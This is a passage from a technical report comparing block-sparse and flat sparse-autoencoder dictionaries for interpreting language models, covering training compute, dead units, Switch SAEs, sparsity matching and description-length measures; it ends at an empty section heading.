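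Every block dictionary in the previous section fixes $b$ and the membership of each block before training starts. The Group SAE post lists the problems with this: some concepts need more than two dimensions, most may need only one, and a concept may belong in several blocks at once. The weekdays, for example, form a circle in two dimensions but also vary along others.

When blocks are too large, some of their columns do little. In the vision dictionaries of Fel and colleagues, for example, blocks of 16 had a mean stable rank (roughly, the number of directions that carry most of the variation) of about three. Unrelated concepts can also fill the unused dimensions. Jerpelea and Ananthram found single blocks of three that held up to three separate one-dimensional features.

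An obvious solution is to mix blocks of several sizes. Jerpelea and Ananthram tried a mixture of 128 single columns, 38 pairs and 90 triples, but it failed under all four selection rules they tested. Selecting blocks by length chose triples too often, because a block with more coordinates tends to be longer. Dividing each length by $\sqrt{b}$ chose single columns too often. Subtracting a penalty proportional to $b$ failed similarly, as did a JumpReLU version with a penalty on the number of active units. By their measurement, a correctly sorted mixture would have had a lower loss than equal blocks, so the difficulty is reaching it through training. Once a feature settles in a block during the first epochs, moving it to another raises the loss over a long stretch that gradient descent doesn't cross. The shuffle result showed the same problem two years earlier in a different architecture.

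SASA keeps one block size and penalises rank instead. Dalili and Mahdavi tested the penalty on synthetic features of one to eight dimensions, with blocks of ten. For eight-dimensional features, the effective rank of the matching blocks should stay near eight, and it fell only slightly, from 8.1 to 7.9. For one-dimensional features it fell from 7.1 to 4.2, which is an improvement but still about four times the feature's true dimension. Explained variance dropped from 98.3 to 97.2 percent. The penalty also doesn't free any columns for other uses, because a block of ten takes up the same memory whether it uses one direction or ten.

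The best block size also depends on the kind of concept. Dalili and Mahdavi compared feature absorption in blocks of two and six on GPT-2, using 12,288 columns and 30 active dimensions. Pairs had less absorption on concepts such as "begins with the letter L", at 7.7 percent compared with 14.9 percent for blocks of six. Blocks of six had less on families such as months and colours, at 7.9 percent compared with 19.3 percent for pairs. A laboratory planning one expensive run would have to pick a block size without knowing which kind of concept will matter to it.

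Learned groups would remove the need to choose. The Group SAE team had several ideas for them:

- Reassign columns every so often, so that columns that fire on the same tokens share a block. The team never tried this, although it is the simplest option and would directly address the shuffle problem.
- Put the columns in a fixed order and treat any unbroken run of active columns as a block on that token. Jannik Brinkmann, who proposed this, probably tried it, but as the post's author recalls, it wasn't especially promising.
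- Give each column a position in a small "group space", pull columns together when they fire together, and push the others apart.

The author tested the last idea on a table of positions, without an SAE attached. It worked when only one pair appeared at a time. When each pair appeared independently with probability 0.1, the true pairs still ended up together, but chance co-occurrences between pairs also shifted the positions, and the whole set formed a ring.

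Another option is to train a flat dictionary and look for groups afterwards. Bhalla and colleagues group columns by when they fire. Directions alone are a poor guide, because columns that span a shape together may be nearly perpendicular, and columns that each cover one stretch of a shape may also point in different directions. Columns that span a shape tend to fire together, while those that each cover one stretch suppress one another, so the firing statistics reveal both kinds of group. Bhalla and colleagues used this method to find a previously unknown shape that tracks the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text.

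Grouping after training matters for size because anyone can apply it to the million-column dictionaries that already exist, but how well it works is less clear. On the synthetic features, Jerpelea and Ananthram measured a recovery of 0.36 for ungrouped flat columns, 0.65 for the better of two grouping methods, and 0.77 for blocks. When the features' occurrences were correlated, the better grouping method fell to 0.59 and the blocks stayed at 0.77. They had earlier tried to recover shapes from flat dictionaries of vision models by grouping columns, without much success.

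### Hardware and dead blocks

A block dictionary with $m$ columns has an encoder and decoder of the same size as a flat one with $m$ columns, so it uses the same memory and nearly the same arithmetic. Computing the block lengths adds about $m$ multiplications per token, compared with $dm$ for the encoder. Choosing the active units is easier because there are only $m/b$ candidates instead of $m$. If a large dictionary is split across several devices, with each block kept whole on one device, each device sends its $s$ longest blocks instead of its $sb$ largest entries, which reduces the number of candidates sent by a factor of $b$.

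Sparse kernels, the routines that skip inactive columns, should handle blocks at least as well as single columns. They would look up $s$ positions per token instead of $sb$ and read $b$ neighbouring columns at each one. The saving is probably small, since a single column of 768 or 4,096 numbers is already a long stretch of memory. This reasoning is based on the formulas, not on timings, so a real implementation could perform differently.

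The Grassmannian version needs an extra correction because training gradually pulls the columns of a block away from perpendicular. Fel and colleagues apply it only once every 20 steps. For blocks of three, the correction takes roughly as much arithmetic as encoding a handful of extra tokens, and each step processes a batch of 8,192.

Dalili and Mahdavi found that on Mistral-7B, producing the activations took about 25 times as long as SASA's forward and backward passes. If the time for those passes grows in proportion to width, they would take slightly longer than producing the activations at a million columns. Memory is the tighter limit. At $d = 4096$, a million columns means about 8.6 billion weights. Storing these with their gradients and the optimizer's running averages in 32-bit numbers takes roughly 137 GB, too much for the single 80 GB processor that SASA used. A flat dictionary of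 the same width would hit the same limit.

Dead blocks could be a bigger worry, since each one wastes $b$ columns. On average, however, a block fires as often as a column in a flat dictionary with the same width and active dimensions:

$$\frac{s}{G} = \frac{sb}{m}.$$

For SASA on GPT-2, both sides come to about 0.49 percent of tokens, so blocks don't start at a disadvantage, although the average doesn't measure how unevenly they fire.

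The standard protection against dead units is an auxiliary loss, which trains neglected units to reconstruct whatever the active ones missed. On GPT-2, SASA counts a coordinate as dead after 100 training steps without activity and trains up to 384 dead coordinates on each token. On Mistral-7B, the thresholds are 1,000 steps and 256 coordinates. An active block passes all its coordinates through, so they normally go silent together, yet the auxiliary loss revives them one at a time, as if they were flat units. Dalili and Mahdavi describe the loss as a stabilising heuristic, and their ablations cover block size and the rank penalty but not this loss. Fel and colleagues instead apply their auxiliary loss to whole blocks, training the next $s$ longest blocks to reconstruct the remaining error, whether or not those blocks are dead. For the version with free columns, they also found that scaling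 the initial encoder so that block lengths start at the right size prevents most dead blocks without any auxiliary loss.

At current sizes these measures seem to be enough. Jerpelea and Ananthram trained a block crosscoder, a dictionary that reconstructs the activations of two models from one shared code, and only one of its 8,192 blocks was dead. We don't know whether this would hold at a million columns. There is some cause for caution, since most of the columns in Anthropic's largest flat dictionary were dead.

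### Reasons not to try

A lab that ranks dictionaries by reconstruction error will nearly always choose a flat one. At the same width and number of active dimensions, every block code is also a valid flat code with signed entries, but most flat codes don't satisfy the block rule. The best flat dictionary therefore can't reconstruct worse than the best block dictionary. SASA's CE scores at 12,288 columns are also below those of the flat TopK dictionary at all four sparsity levels, by 0.5 to 2.9 points, with the largest gap at the sparsest setting. The block codes that did score higher on this measure were compared with older ReLU SAEs. This was true of the Group SAE on GPT-2 and of SASA on Mistral-7B, where SASA scored 95.1 percent against 94.1.

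In 2024 it wasn't clear what to measure instead. A block whose columns respond to related words may hold one two-dimensional feature or two ordinary features that tend to occur together, and the Group SAE team had only a few known circles to check against. The post's author also came to doubt whether dictionaries suit the problem, and gives the embedding layer as an example. That layer has one vector per token, so a flat dictionary with a column for each token reconstructs it perfectly with a single active column. But the embeddings also form shapes, such as a rough circle of weekdays, and there are likely many more such shapes than tokens. The post recommends the direction only to people with an intuition for where a good idea might lie, and warns that nested dictionaries and clustering would be hard baselines to beat.

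By 2026 there were better measures, including description length and the absorption tests, but Fel and colleagues, whose block dictionaries were the widest, still had a reason to avoid large language models. They suspect that block sparsity applied directly to language or video would fit poorly, much as a flat dictionary fits curved shapes poorly, and they expect hierarchical or temporal structure to need another kind of unit. They have not shown this, and SASA's lower absorption on concept families in GPT-2 is some evidence against it. Still, their suspicion makes them unlikely to attempt a compute-intensive run on text next.

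Of the laboratories with the largest budgets, Google DeepMind has been moving towards using the dictionaries it already has and Anthropic towards cross-layer transcoders, while open projects such as that of He and colleagues have used their compute to cover many layers. Transcoders could still use blocks, since a transcoder also writes its output as a sum of learned directions, and Jerpelea and Ananthram had little trouble extending blocks to crosscoders once they reserved some blocks for each model. Google DeepMind stated its preference in December 2025, before SASA and the block-sparse featurizers appeared, so it can't have been judging either.

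## Matching parameters, compute and training tokens

Flat and block dictionaries of equal width need the same memory and nearly the same arithmetic, so the simplest designs are easy to compare at equal compute. Most of the difficulty comes from deciding what else to count, above all the compute used to run the language model to get the activations.

### Counting weights

An encoder that maps $d$ numbers to $m$ has $dm$ weights, and the decoder has another $dm$, so a dictionary has about $2dm$ parameters (the offsets add only $m + d$). Grouping the columns into blocks doesn't change this count, so a flat dictionary and an untied block dictionary have the same number of parameters when $m = Gb$.

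The Grassmannian version reuses its decoder as its encoder, so it stores $dm$ weights and one scale factor, about half as many parameters as the flat dictionary. Keeping the columns perpendicular and of unit length removes a little more freedom, but for a block of three in 768 dimensions that is only 6 numbers out of 2,304. At an equal parameter count, it could have $2m$ columns to the flat dictionary's $m$. But sharing weights saves no arithmetic, because the dictionary still multiplies by the matrix once to encode and once to decode. With $2m$ columns it would take twice as much compute to train, and with $m$ columns it would have half the parameters, so no width matches both. The clean solution is to tie the flat baseline's encoder and decoder too, as the $b = 1$ runs of the Grassmannian design do in the grid that Fel and colleagues trained.

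That grid has a different problem: because it fixes the number of blocks, its blocks of four have about four times the weights and training compute of the flat baseline beside them. It does contain a properly matched set, though. All of these configurations have 32,768 columns and 64 active dimensions:

| Block size $b$ | Blocks $G$ | Active blocks $s$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,768 | 64 |
| 2 | 16,384 | 32 |
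| 4 | 8,192 | 16 |
| 8 | 4,096 | 8 |

The published plots arrange the runs by number of blocks, so a reader has to look across panels to find these four.

### Training cost per token

The usual unit of compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication. Multiplying a vector by a $d \times m$ matrix takes $dm$ multiplications and about as many additions, or $2dm$ FLOPs. Mudide and colleagues list six computations of this size in a training step:

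- the encoder's forward pass;
- the decoder's forward pass;
- the gradient for the decoder weights;
- the gradient for the code;
- the gradient for the encoder weights;
- the gradient for the offset $c$.

Together they cost $12dm$ FLOPs per token. This agrees with the general rule that training a network takes about six FLOPs per active parameter per token, since a dictionary has $2dm$ parameters. (The last item is avoidable. All tokens share one offset, so a program can add up their gradients first and multiply by the encoder once per batch.)

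Most of this work multiplies by zero. If only $k$ coordinates of the code are active, where $k = sb$ for a block dictionary, five of the six computations need only $k$ columns. Gao and colleagues wrote sparse kernels that exploit this. The encoder's forward pass is the exception, because nobody knows which entries are the largest before computing all of them. The cost falls from $12dm$ to

$$2dm + 10dk,$$

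a saving by a factor of $6/(1 + 5k/m)$, which can't exceed six. For SASA's main configuration on GPT-2 small, with 24,576 columns and 120 active dimensions, the count drops from 226 million FLOPs per token to 39 million. A flat dictionary with the same $m$ and $k$ has exactly the same count.

Mudide and colleagues note that, with these kernels in place, the dense encoder pass limits speed and the encoder's raw output limits memory. For a million columns and a batch of 4,096 tokens, that output is 4.3 billion numbers, or 17 GB in 32-bit format. Blocks don't help with either limit, because the encoder has to compute every coordinate before it can compare the lengths of the blocks.

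The auxiliary loss for dead units needs its own decoder pass, plus gradients for the decoder and the code. In a dense implementation, this adds about $6dm$ FLOPs per token, raising the total by half. With sparse kernels, it adds $8d$ FLOPs for each coordinate the loss revives. SASA limits the loss to 384 dead coordinates on GPT-2, so it adds at most 2.4 million FLOPs per token, about 6 percent of the total. Flat TopK SAEs trained with the recipe of Gao and colleagues need the same kind of extra compute, so it only affects the comparison if one dictionary uses the loss and the other doesn't.

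### Costs paid once per step

Some of the extra computation in a block dictionary depends on the weights and not the tokens, so it runs once per batch. The largest such computation is SASA's rank penalty, which sums the singular values of $D_gE_g$ over all blocks.

How much this costs depends on how the program computes it. $D_gE_g$ is a $d \times d$ matrix. Dalili and Mahdavi point out that the sum of its singular values equals the trace of the square root of $(D_gE_g)^\top D_gE_g$. Taken literally, with the full matrices, this would be ruinous: for SASA on GPT-2, multiplying out the products for all 4,096 blocks would take four times the arithmetic of the rest of the training step, and on Mistral-7B about 85 times. But each matrix has rank at most $b$, and its nonzero singular values are the square roots of the eigenvalues of

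$$(D_g^\top D_g)(E_gE_g^\top),$$

which is only $b \times b$. Forming the two factors takes $4db^2$ FLOPs per block. Allowing twice as much again for the gradients, and adding up over $m/b$ blocks, gives $12dbm$ per step. Spread over a batch of $B$ tokens and divided by the $12dm$ of dense training, the overhead is simply

$$\frac{b}{B}.$$

SASA trains on batches of 4,096 tokens, so this overhead is 0.15 percent of a training step's compute for the blocks of six on GPT-2 and 0.20 percent for the blocks of eight on Mistral-7B. With sparse kernels, the rest of the step takes just over a sixth of the compute, and the overhead rises to roughly 1 percent.

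The Grassmannian design has no rank penalty, but its columns must be kept perpendicular. The standard method, a QR decomposition, takes about $4dbm$ FLOPs for the whole dictionary. Running it on every step, instead of every twentieth, would increase the compute for dense training by a fraction of only $b/3B$, or 0.02 percent for blocks of three and a batch of 4,096. The true overhead of both operations is probably somewhat higher than these FLOP counts suggest, because graphics processors handle thousands of tiny decompositions less efficiently than one large matrix product, but it would have to be many times higher to matter.

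### The language model's share

Every training example comes from a forward pass through the subject model, the language model under study. If that model has $P$ parameters, the pass costs about $2P$ FLOPs per token, one multiplication and one addition for each weight. The full bill for training a dictionary on $n$ fresh tokens is then

$$n\,(2P + 12dm).$$

The dictionary becomes the larger of the two costs when $12dm > 2P$, that is, when

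$$m > \frac{P}{6d}.$$

Mistral-7B has about 7.2 billion parameters and $d = 4096$, which puts the threshold at roughly 290,000 columns. With sparse kernels the dictionary costs about $2dm$ and the threshold moves up to $P/d$, nearly 1.8 million. The same arithmetic for other models that have appeared so far:

| Subject model | $P$ | Threshold, dense training | Threshold, sparse kernels |
|---|---|---|---|
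| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 27,000 | 160,000 |
| Mistral-7B | 7.2 billion | 290,000 | 1.8 million |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9 billion | 420,000 | 2.5 million |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 840,000 | 5.0 million |

SASA's Mistral-7B dictionary, with 32,768 columns, is far below both thresholds, so nearly all of the compute goes into producing activations, and an equal-compute comparison is nearly an equal-token comparison. On GPT-2 small, the main SASA dictionary is just under the dense threshold and the 49,152-column one is well over it. The million-column Gemma dictionaries are over the dense threshold but under the sparse one, so the compute for producing activations and the compute for training the dictionary both matter.

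Dalili and Mahdavi found that producing activations from Mistral-7B took about 25 times as long as training on them, averaged over 20 runs. These formulas give 14.4 billion FLOPs per token for the language model and 1.6 billion for densely trained SASA, a ratio of 9. The ratio would be 53 with sparse kernels, so the measured time ratio falls between the two. If training time grows in proportion to width, the measured ratio implies a break-even point of about 820,000 columns, almost three times the dense threshold.

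Some of that factor of 25 is avoidable. The timing covers a full pass through all 32 layers of Mistral-7B, but the activations come from layer 8. Stopping there would take about a quarter of the work, which would reduce the ratio to around 6 and the dense threshold to about 70,000 columns.

FLOP counts and running time can also differ for other reasons. The $2P$ rule ignores the attention between tokens, but at SASA's context length of 512 that adds only a percent or two. Numerical precision probably matters more, since processors handle 16-bit numbers much faster than 32-bit ones. Sparse kernels can also spend longer fetching columns from memory than multiplying them. Writing activations to storage and updating the weights take time too, but use hardly any FLOPs. None of these effects has a fixed relation to the FLOP count, so a careful comparison would report both the count and the hours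 on named hardware.

Counting the language model's compute makes an existing comparison look less unequal. On Mistral-7B, Dalili and Mahdavi compare SASA with a published flat SAE that has twice the width and was trained on twice the tokens. The flat SAE used four times SASA's compute if we count only the dictionary, and 2.2 times if we also count computing the activations. Their GPT-2 comparison has the same imbalance (24,576 columns and 300 million tokens for the flat SAE, against 12,288 and 150 million for SASA), where the ratios are 4 and 2.6.

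If a team stores activations and trains $K$ dictionaries on the same set, each dictionary accounts for only $1/K$ of the language model's compute, and the threshold falls to $P/(6dK)$. With ten dictionaries on Mistral-7B, the threshold is about 29,000 columns, less than SASA's width. Repeated passes over the stored data also lower the threshold. Fel and colleagues trained 288 dictionaries with three passes over stored activations, so running DINOv3 added very little compute per dictionary. However, storing 500 million Mistral-7B activations in 16-bit format takes about 4 TB of disk space.

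The compute budget can reasonably be defined in two ways. For someone who wants a single dictionary for a new model, it should include the compute used to generate activations. For someone running a sweep, it should mostly count the compute used to train the dictionaries. The first budget favors methods that need fewer tokens, and the second favors methods that do less arithmetic per token.

### A ranking that depends on the rule

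The Switch SAE experiments of 2024 show how much this choice can matter. A Switch SAE runs only one of its $N$ experts on each token, so the compute per token is about $12dm/N$ instead of $12dm$. Mudide and colleagues trained all their main dictionaries on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with about 820 million tokens of web text.

In the comparison at equal FLOPs, the flat TopK, ReLU and Gated SAEs had 24,576 columns each. (A Gated SAE computes separately which columns are active and how strongly.) The Switch SAEs had 2, 4 or 8 experts with 24,576 columns each, so the largest had 196,608 columns in total. With 8 to 128 active columns, the Switch SAEs had lower reconstruction error and higher CE scores than all three flat designs, and they improved as the number of experts grew.

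Then they held the total width at 24,576 and divided it among 16, 32, 64 or 128 experts. The Switch SAEs did consistently worse than the TopK SAEs on both measures, though mostly better than the ReLU and Gated SAEs. They came closest to TopK when few columns were active.

A series of runs at increasing sizes, with 32 active columns and 8 or 64 experts, showed the same trade-off. The Switch SAEs often reached the same error as TopK with about a tenth of the compute, but needed more columns. Adding experts made them more efficient in compute and less efficient in parameters. The gap at equal width shrank as the dictionaries grew, so Mudide and colleagues suggested that it might be imperceptible at large scale, though they didn't test that beyond GPT-2-sized runs.

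The equal-width penalty also depends heavily on where in the model the activations come from. These are CE scores for 8 experts and 64 active columns, at the same width as the flat dictionary:

| Activations | TopK | Switch |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 layer 8, residual stream | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| GPT-2 layer 8, attention output | 93.8% | 84.8% |
| GPT-2 layer 8, MLP output | 86.8% | 80.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B layer 12, residual stream | 99.1% | 98.9% |

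The Switch SAE arguably performs as well as the flat SAE on the residual stream, but it scores nine points lower on attention outputs.

Duplication explains at least part of the penalty. In the Switch SAEs, 5 to 10 percent of columns had a near-copy, meaning another column with a cosine similarity above 0.9, presumably because experts can't share columns. Essentially no columns in the flat TopK SAEs did. Results were consistent with this in an automated interpretability test, which checked whether a language model could predict from a written explanation where a column fires. At equal FLOPs, Switch and TopK columns did about equally well. At equal width, the Switch columns had more correct detections and more false alarms, which Mudide and colleagues attribute to duplicates of frequent features.

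The paper's headline saving of up to 128 times fewer FLOPs also needs a correction, which follows from its own formula. The paper drops the router's $dN$ parameters as negligible. They are at most 0.3 percent of all parameters, but the router runs on every token, while each expert runs on only some. With 128 experts, each expert has just 192 columns, and the router makes up a quarter of the parameters active on a token. Including the router reduces the saving to 96 times. Also counting a full forward pass of GPT-2 small for every token reduces it to about a factor of two.

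*Beyond Redundancy*, the 2025 follow-up, runs several experts at once and aims to reduce duplicate features. Fel and colleagues describe it as rescaling the experts' features to undo the redundancy that single-expert routing causes. Each additional expert requires another encoder pass, so the method uses more compute to regain parameter efficiency. Routing did not become standard for the largest dictionaries. The million-column SAEs of Gemma Scope 2 run every column on every token.

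This reversal can't happen with untied blocks, because setting $m = Gb$ matches both parameters and FLOPs. Similar problems can still arise with block dictionaries. Matching the number of units instead of the number of columns gives the block dictionary $b$ times the compute, and tying the weights changes the ratio of parameters to FLOPs by a factor of two. The number of active units or active dimensions has to be chosen separately, since $10dk$ is tiny beside $2dm$ and the arithmetic above therefore hardly constrains it.

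When results are close, the compute budget should include the compute spent on tuning. On the synthetic shapes, Fel and colleagues report each method at its best configuration from a sweep over the number of blocks, the number of active blocks and the block size $b$. A flat dictionary has $b = 1$ by definition, so fewer configurations are tried for it. This difference is unlikely to explain the large gap in recovery on those shapes.

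### Matching tokens

The remaining quantity is $n$, the number of training tokens. The obvious rule is to train both dictionaries on the same number. Dalili and Mahdavi do this in their main GPT-2 comparison, where every model is trained on 300 million tokens of the same text with the same optimizer, learning rate and decay schedule. The training setups still differ slightly, because SASA normalises its inputs and warms up its learning rate over the first 1,000 steps, and the flat baselines do neither.

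Comparing the two kinds of dictionary at equal tokens is fair only if both are about equally close to convergence when training stops. Gao and colleagues distinguish between making the best use of a fixed compute budget, even if the dictionary is still improving when it runs out, and training until the dictionary stops improving, however much compute that takes. For flat TopK dictionaries of width $m$, they found that the tokens needed for convergence grow roughly as $m^{0.6}$ on GPT-2 small and $m^{0.65}$ on GPT-4. Doubling the width on GPT-2 small therefore takes about 1.5 times the tokens and, because each token also takes twice the compute, about three times the dictionary compute. They add that this trend must eventually break, because otherwise the number of tokens per column would shrink toward zero.

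Under these exponents, a dictionary with 49,152 columns needs about 2.3 times as many tokens as one with 12,288 to get equally close to convergence, so a sweep that trains both on the same number of tokens leaves the wider one further from convergence. No comparable exponent exists for block dictionaries. Dalili and Mahdavi fixed their training length in advance, as did Fel and colleagues, so their results don't show whether block or flat dictionaries converge sooner.

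Using the same learning rate for both kinds of dictionary can also favour one of them. Gao and colleagues found that the largest usable rate falls as $1/\sqrt{m}$, and that the best rate for training to convergence is about a quarter of the best rate for a fixed compute budget. Blocks and single columns may have different optimal learning rates, so each should be tuned separately.

### Do fragmented dictionaries need more data?

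Dalili and Mahdavi argue that equal tokens may actually hide an advantage of blocks. Their reasoning starts from a flat dictionary that has split one feature over $N$ columns, with one column active at a time. Each column handles its own slice of the feature, and training can only shape a column if examples from its slice turn up. This is the coupon collector's problem: someone who wants all $N$ coupons has to draw many more than $N$. For every column to receive at least one example with probability $1 - \delta$, the number of examples of the feature must be at least

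$$(N-1)\,\ln\frac{N(1-\delta)}{\delta}.$$

A block only has to find the subspace. For a feature of dimension $r$ and radius $t$, they prove that

$$128\,r^2\,\ln\!\left(\frac{2d}{\delta}\right)\frac{t^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

examples are enough to estimate it to within an error of $\varepsilon$. Combined with their earlier result that $N$ grows at least as fast as $(t/\varepsilon)^{r-1}$, this means that the flat dictionary's requirement eventually overtakes the block's when the feature has many dimensions. For a six-dimensional feature, cutting the error tenfold multiplies the lower bound on $N$ by 100,000, while the block's bound grows by a factor of 100.

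For a ring, however, the two bounds do not show this. The flat dictionary needs 16 columns for an error of 10 percent and, with $\delta = 0.05$, at least 86 examples. The block's formula, with $d = 4096$, gives about 615,000 examples. The gap widens as the error $\varepsilon$ shrinks, because for $r = 2$ the flat requirement grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon$ and the block's as $1/\varepsilon^2$.

The block's bound is very loose, though. The theorem assumes noiseless examples that lie exactly in the feature's plane, and any two of those determine the plane unless they fall on one line. In that idealised setting, the fair comparison is 2 examples against 86, which favours the block after all. With noise and other active features, the block would need more than two examples, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

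The other assumptions are just as strong. The feature appears alone and takes every value on its sphere with equal probability. The flat dictionary may use only one column at a time for the feature, and if it could use $r$, it would not need to split the feature into slices. Its columns are also fixed in advance, so the coupon count measures how many examples it takes to see every slice, not to learn the columns. If weekdays are seven separate states, as Gupta and colleagues' experiments suggest, seven columns suffice at any precision and the requirement stops growing at about 30 examples. Dalili and Mahdavi claim only that subspace estimation can require fewer activations under their single-feature model.

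This probably doesn't matter for common concepts, since 500 million tokens contain months and weekdays many thousands of times, but it could matter for rare ones. A ring-shaped concept that occurs once in ten million tokens would appear about 50 times in SASA's Mistral-7B data. That is enough to determine a plane if the noise is low, but too few to be confident of filling all 16 slices. Training both kinds of dictionary on 30, 100 and 300 million tokens and scoring them separately on rare and common concepts would test the idea with little compute. If blocks do need less data, the saving would matter most below the $P/(6d)$ threshold, where producing activations takes most of the compute.

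## Matching active dimensions and description length

Dictionaries with the same number of parameters can differ in how many columns each token may use. Dalili and Mahdavi trained flat TopK dictionaries of 12,288 columns on GPT-2 small and varied only the number of active columns. The CE score rose from 98.7 percent with 30 active columns to 99.8 percent with 240. A comparison therefore has to match sparsity as well as size, and there are several defensible ways to count sparsity when a dictionary has blocks.

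### Equal dimensions, equal units or equal bits

The block dictionary in the opening section's example has 4,096 blocks of six columns each, with 20 blocks active. It could be compared with a flat dictionary of the same width, 24,576 columns, that has 120 active columns to match active dimensions, 20 to match active units, or 15 to match support bits. Specifying the support takes about 179 bits for the block code and 1,089 for the flat code with 120 active columns, because the flat code has six times as many active units, chosen from a list six times as long.

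Matching the number of active dimensions favours the flat dictionary, which can combine any 120 columns, while the block dictionary can only use columns in groups of six. Matching the number of active units favours the block dictionary, because each of its units carries six numbers and a flat unit carries one. Matching support bits favours the block dictionary slightly more than matching active units does.

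The code also has to include the values, not just the support. Suppose a signed value takes 8 bits and a non-negative one takes 7, since it needs no sign. The block code then uses 179 bits for the support and 960 for the values, or 1,139 in total, and a flat dictionary can have 67 active columns for the same total. If signed values take 4 bits and non-negative ones take 3, it can have 49. "Equal bits" can therefore mean 15, 49 or 67 active columns, depending on how precise the values need to be. As the precision rises, the values take up nearly all of the bits and the matching number of active columns approaches 120.

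Besides adding one bit per value, signs affect which vectors a code can represent. Six signed coordinates can reach every part of the subspace they span, while six non-negative ones can reach only one of its 64 sign patterns. A flat dictionary can make up for this by adding an opposite column for each existing one, which doubles its width to 49,152 columns and doubles its parameters. With 120 columns active, the support then takes about 1,209 bits, which is the original 1,089 plus one bit for each active column, because the choice of column now encodes the sign.

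In flat dictionaries the sign may carry little information, since Gao and colleagues found that the largest entries are almost always positive. In a block that represents the months as a ring, both coordinates change sign over the year. A signed block dictionary therefore has some extra freedom compared with an ordinary non-negative SAE at equal active dimensions. Using a signed flat baseline would remove this difference.

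### The rules applied to GPT-2

Dalili and Mahdavi's published CE scores show how much it matters whether dictionaries are matched on active dimensions or description length. The table covers their dictionaries of 12,288 columns, which SASA groups into 2,048 blocks of six. The bit counts are calculated from the published settings, with 8 bits for each signed SASA value and 7 for each non-negative TopK value.

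| Dictionary | Active units | Active dimensions | Support bits | Support plus values | CE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 30 | 30 | 300 | 510 | 98.7% |
| TopK | 60 | 60 | 543 | 963 | 99.2% |
| TopK | 120 | 120 | 969 | 1,809 | 99.5% |
| TopK | 240 | 240 | 1,700 | 3,380 | 99.8% |
| SASA | 5 | 30 | 48 | 288 | 95.8% |
| SASA | 10 | 60 | 88 | 568 | 97.3% |
| SASA | 20 | 120 | 159 | 1,119 | 98.5% |
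| SASA | 40 | 240 | 280 | 2,200 | 99.3% |

TopK scores higher than SASA in every comparison at equal active dimensions. When the two are matched on support bits instead, SASA scores higher. With 40 blocks, SASA uses 280 bits and scores 99.3 percent, while TopK uses 300 bits and scores 98.7 percent.

SASA and TopK have similar CE scores at equal active units. With 40 blocks, SASA does slightly better than TopK with 60 columns. Nobody ran TopK with 20 or 10 columns, but extrapolating its trend gives roughly 98.3 and 97.2 percent, compared with SASA's 98.5 and 97.3. If that extrapolation is about right, the five extra numbers in each block add little to the CE score at these settings.

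TopK is well ahead again when the values are also counted. With 30 active columns, it takes 510 bits and outscores SASA, which takes 1,119. The order reverses only if a signed value takes less than about 1.2 bits, barely more than its sign alone. The fixed 8 bits per value overstate what blocks need, because a coordinate that hardly varies needs fewer. But even if SASA sent only three of the six values in each block, it would still take 639 bits.

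This calculation is crude because the CE scores come from codes at full precision and the two dictionaries don't reach exactly the same score. A proper comparison would set the same error for both dictionaries and then count the full description length each needs to reach it.

### What description length counts

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, proposed such a count for sparse autoencoders. They imagine sending activations to a friend who has the decoder. The sender transmits the code for each activation, and the friend rebuilds the activation to within an agreed error. Of two dictionaries that meet the error, the better explanation is the one that needs fewer bits. Their simple upper bound for a flat dictionary is

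$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 m),$$

where $B$ is the number of bits per value. A typical GPT-2 dictionary with 25,000 columns, 65 of them active, comes to 1,405 bits per token at $B = 7$. Sending the 768 raw activation values at the same precision would take 5,376.

The bound overstates the bits needed for the support because it includes the order in which the active columns are listed, which carries no information. The exact binomial count gives a total of about 1,100 bits. The overstatement grows with the number of active units, so the bound exaggerates the advantage of blocks. In the running example, with 120 active dimensions, the bound gives a support gap of 1,510 bits between the flat and block dictionaries, but the true gap is 910 bits.

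Description length also discourages the extreme sparsity that a simple count of active units rewards. Ayonrinde and colleagues consider a dictionary with one column for every possible 128-token text and one column active at a time. They give its description length as 13,993 bits, but their formula gives 2,006. They seem to have multiplied by the 7 bits instead of adding them. Both figures are higher than the typical SAE's description length, even though this dictionary's $L_0$ is 1.

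By the same logic, feature splitting can lengthen the description. Take two independent yes-or-no concepts, each present on 10 percent of tokens. A dictionary can use one column for each, or it can add a third column for when both are present and reserve the first two for when only one is. Splitting lowers the average number of active columns from 0.20 to 0.19. But if the coder encodes each column separately, the description length rises from 0.938 to 0.954 bits per token. When the concepts often occur together, splitting gives the shorter description.

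Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the criterion only on images of handwritten digits. Among dictionaries with the same reconstruction error, the one with the shortest description had learned pen strokes. Sparser dictionaries had learned something close to whole digits, and denser ones had learned small fragments. This result is encouraging, but it is little evidence of how well the criterion works on a language model.

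Fel and colleagues extended the count to blocks and included the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. In this report's notation, the description length at allowed error $\delta$ is

$$L_\delta(x) = \log_2\binom{G}{s} + L_\delta(z) + L_\delta(r) + \frac{1}{N}L(D).$$

The support term works as above. In their runs it ranges from 81 bits (8 of 4,096 blocks) to 664 (64 of 32,768).

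The code term covers the values inside the active blocks:

$$L_\delta(z) = \sum_{g=1}^{G} p_g \sum_{j=1}^{b} \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{\sigma_{gj}^2}{\delta}\right).$$

Here $p_g$ is the share of tokens on which block $g$ fires, and $\sigma_{gj}^2$ is the variance of its code along its $j$-th principal direction on those tokens. A direction whose variance is 15 times the allowed error takes 2 bits, and one at 255 times takes 4. Directions that hardly vary add almost no bits, so this measure is fairer to blocks than counting a fixed 8 bits per value.

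The residual $r = x - \hat{x}$ has to be sent too, as far as it exceeds the allowed error. Its cost has the same form, summed over the $d$ variances $\lambda_a$ of the residual:

$$L_\delta(r) = \sum_{a=1}^{d} \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{\lambda_a}{\delta}\right).$$

This term is what lets the formula compare dictionaries that reconstruct unequally well, because a worse dictionary pays for the part it missed.

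The last term is the number of bits needed to send the decoder, divided by the $N$ activations it will decode. A subspace of dimension $b$ has $b(d-b)$ free parameters, and each takes $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 N$ bits. For the widest dictionary in the study, 32,768 blocks of four, the term is about 13 bits per activation when $N$ is 100 million and 1.5 bits when $N$ is a billion. The encoder adds no bits because the receiver never uses it.

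### Setting the allowed error

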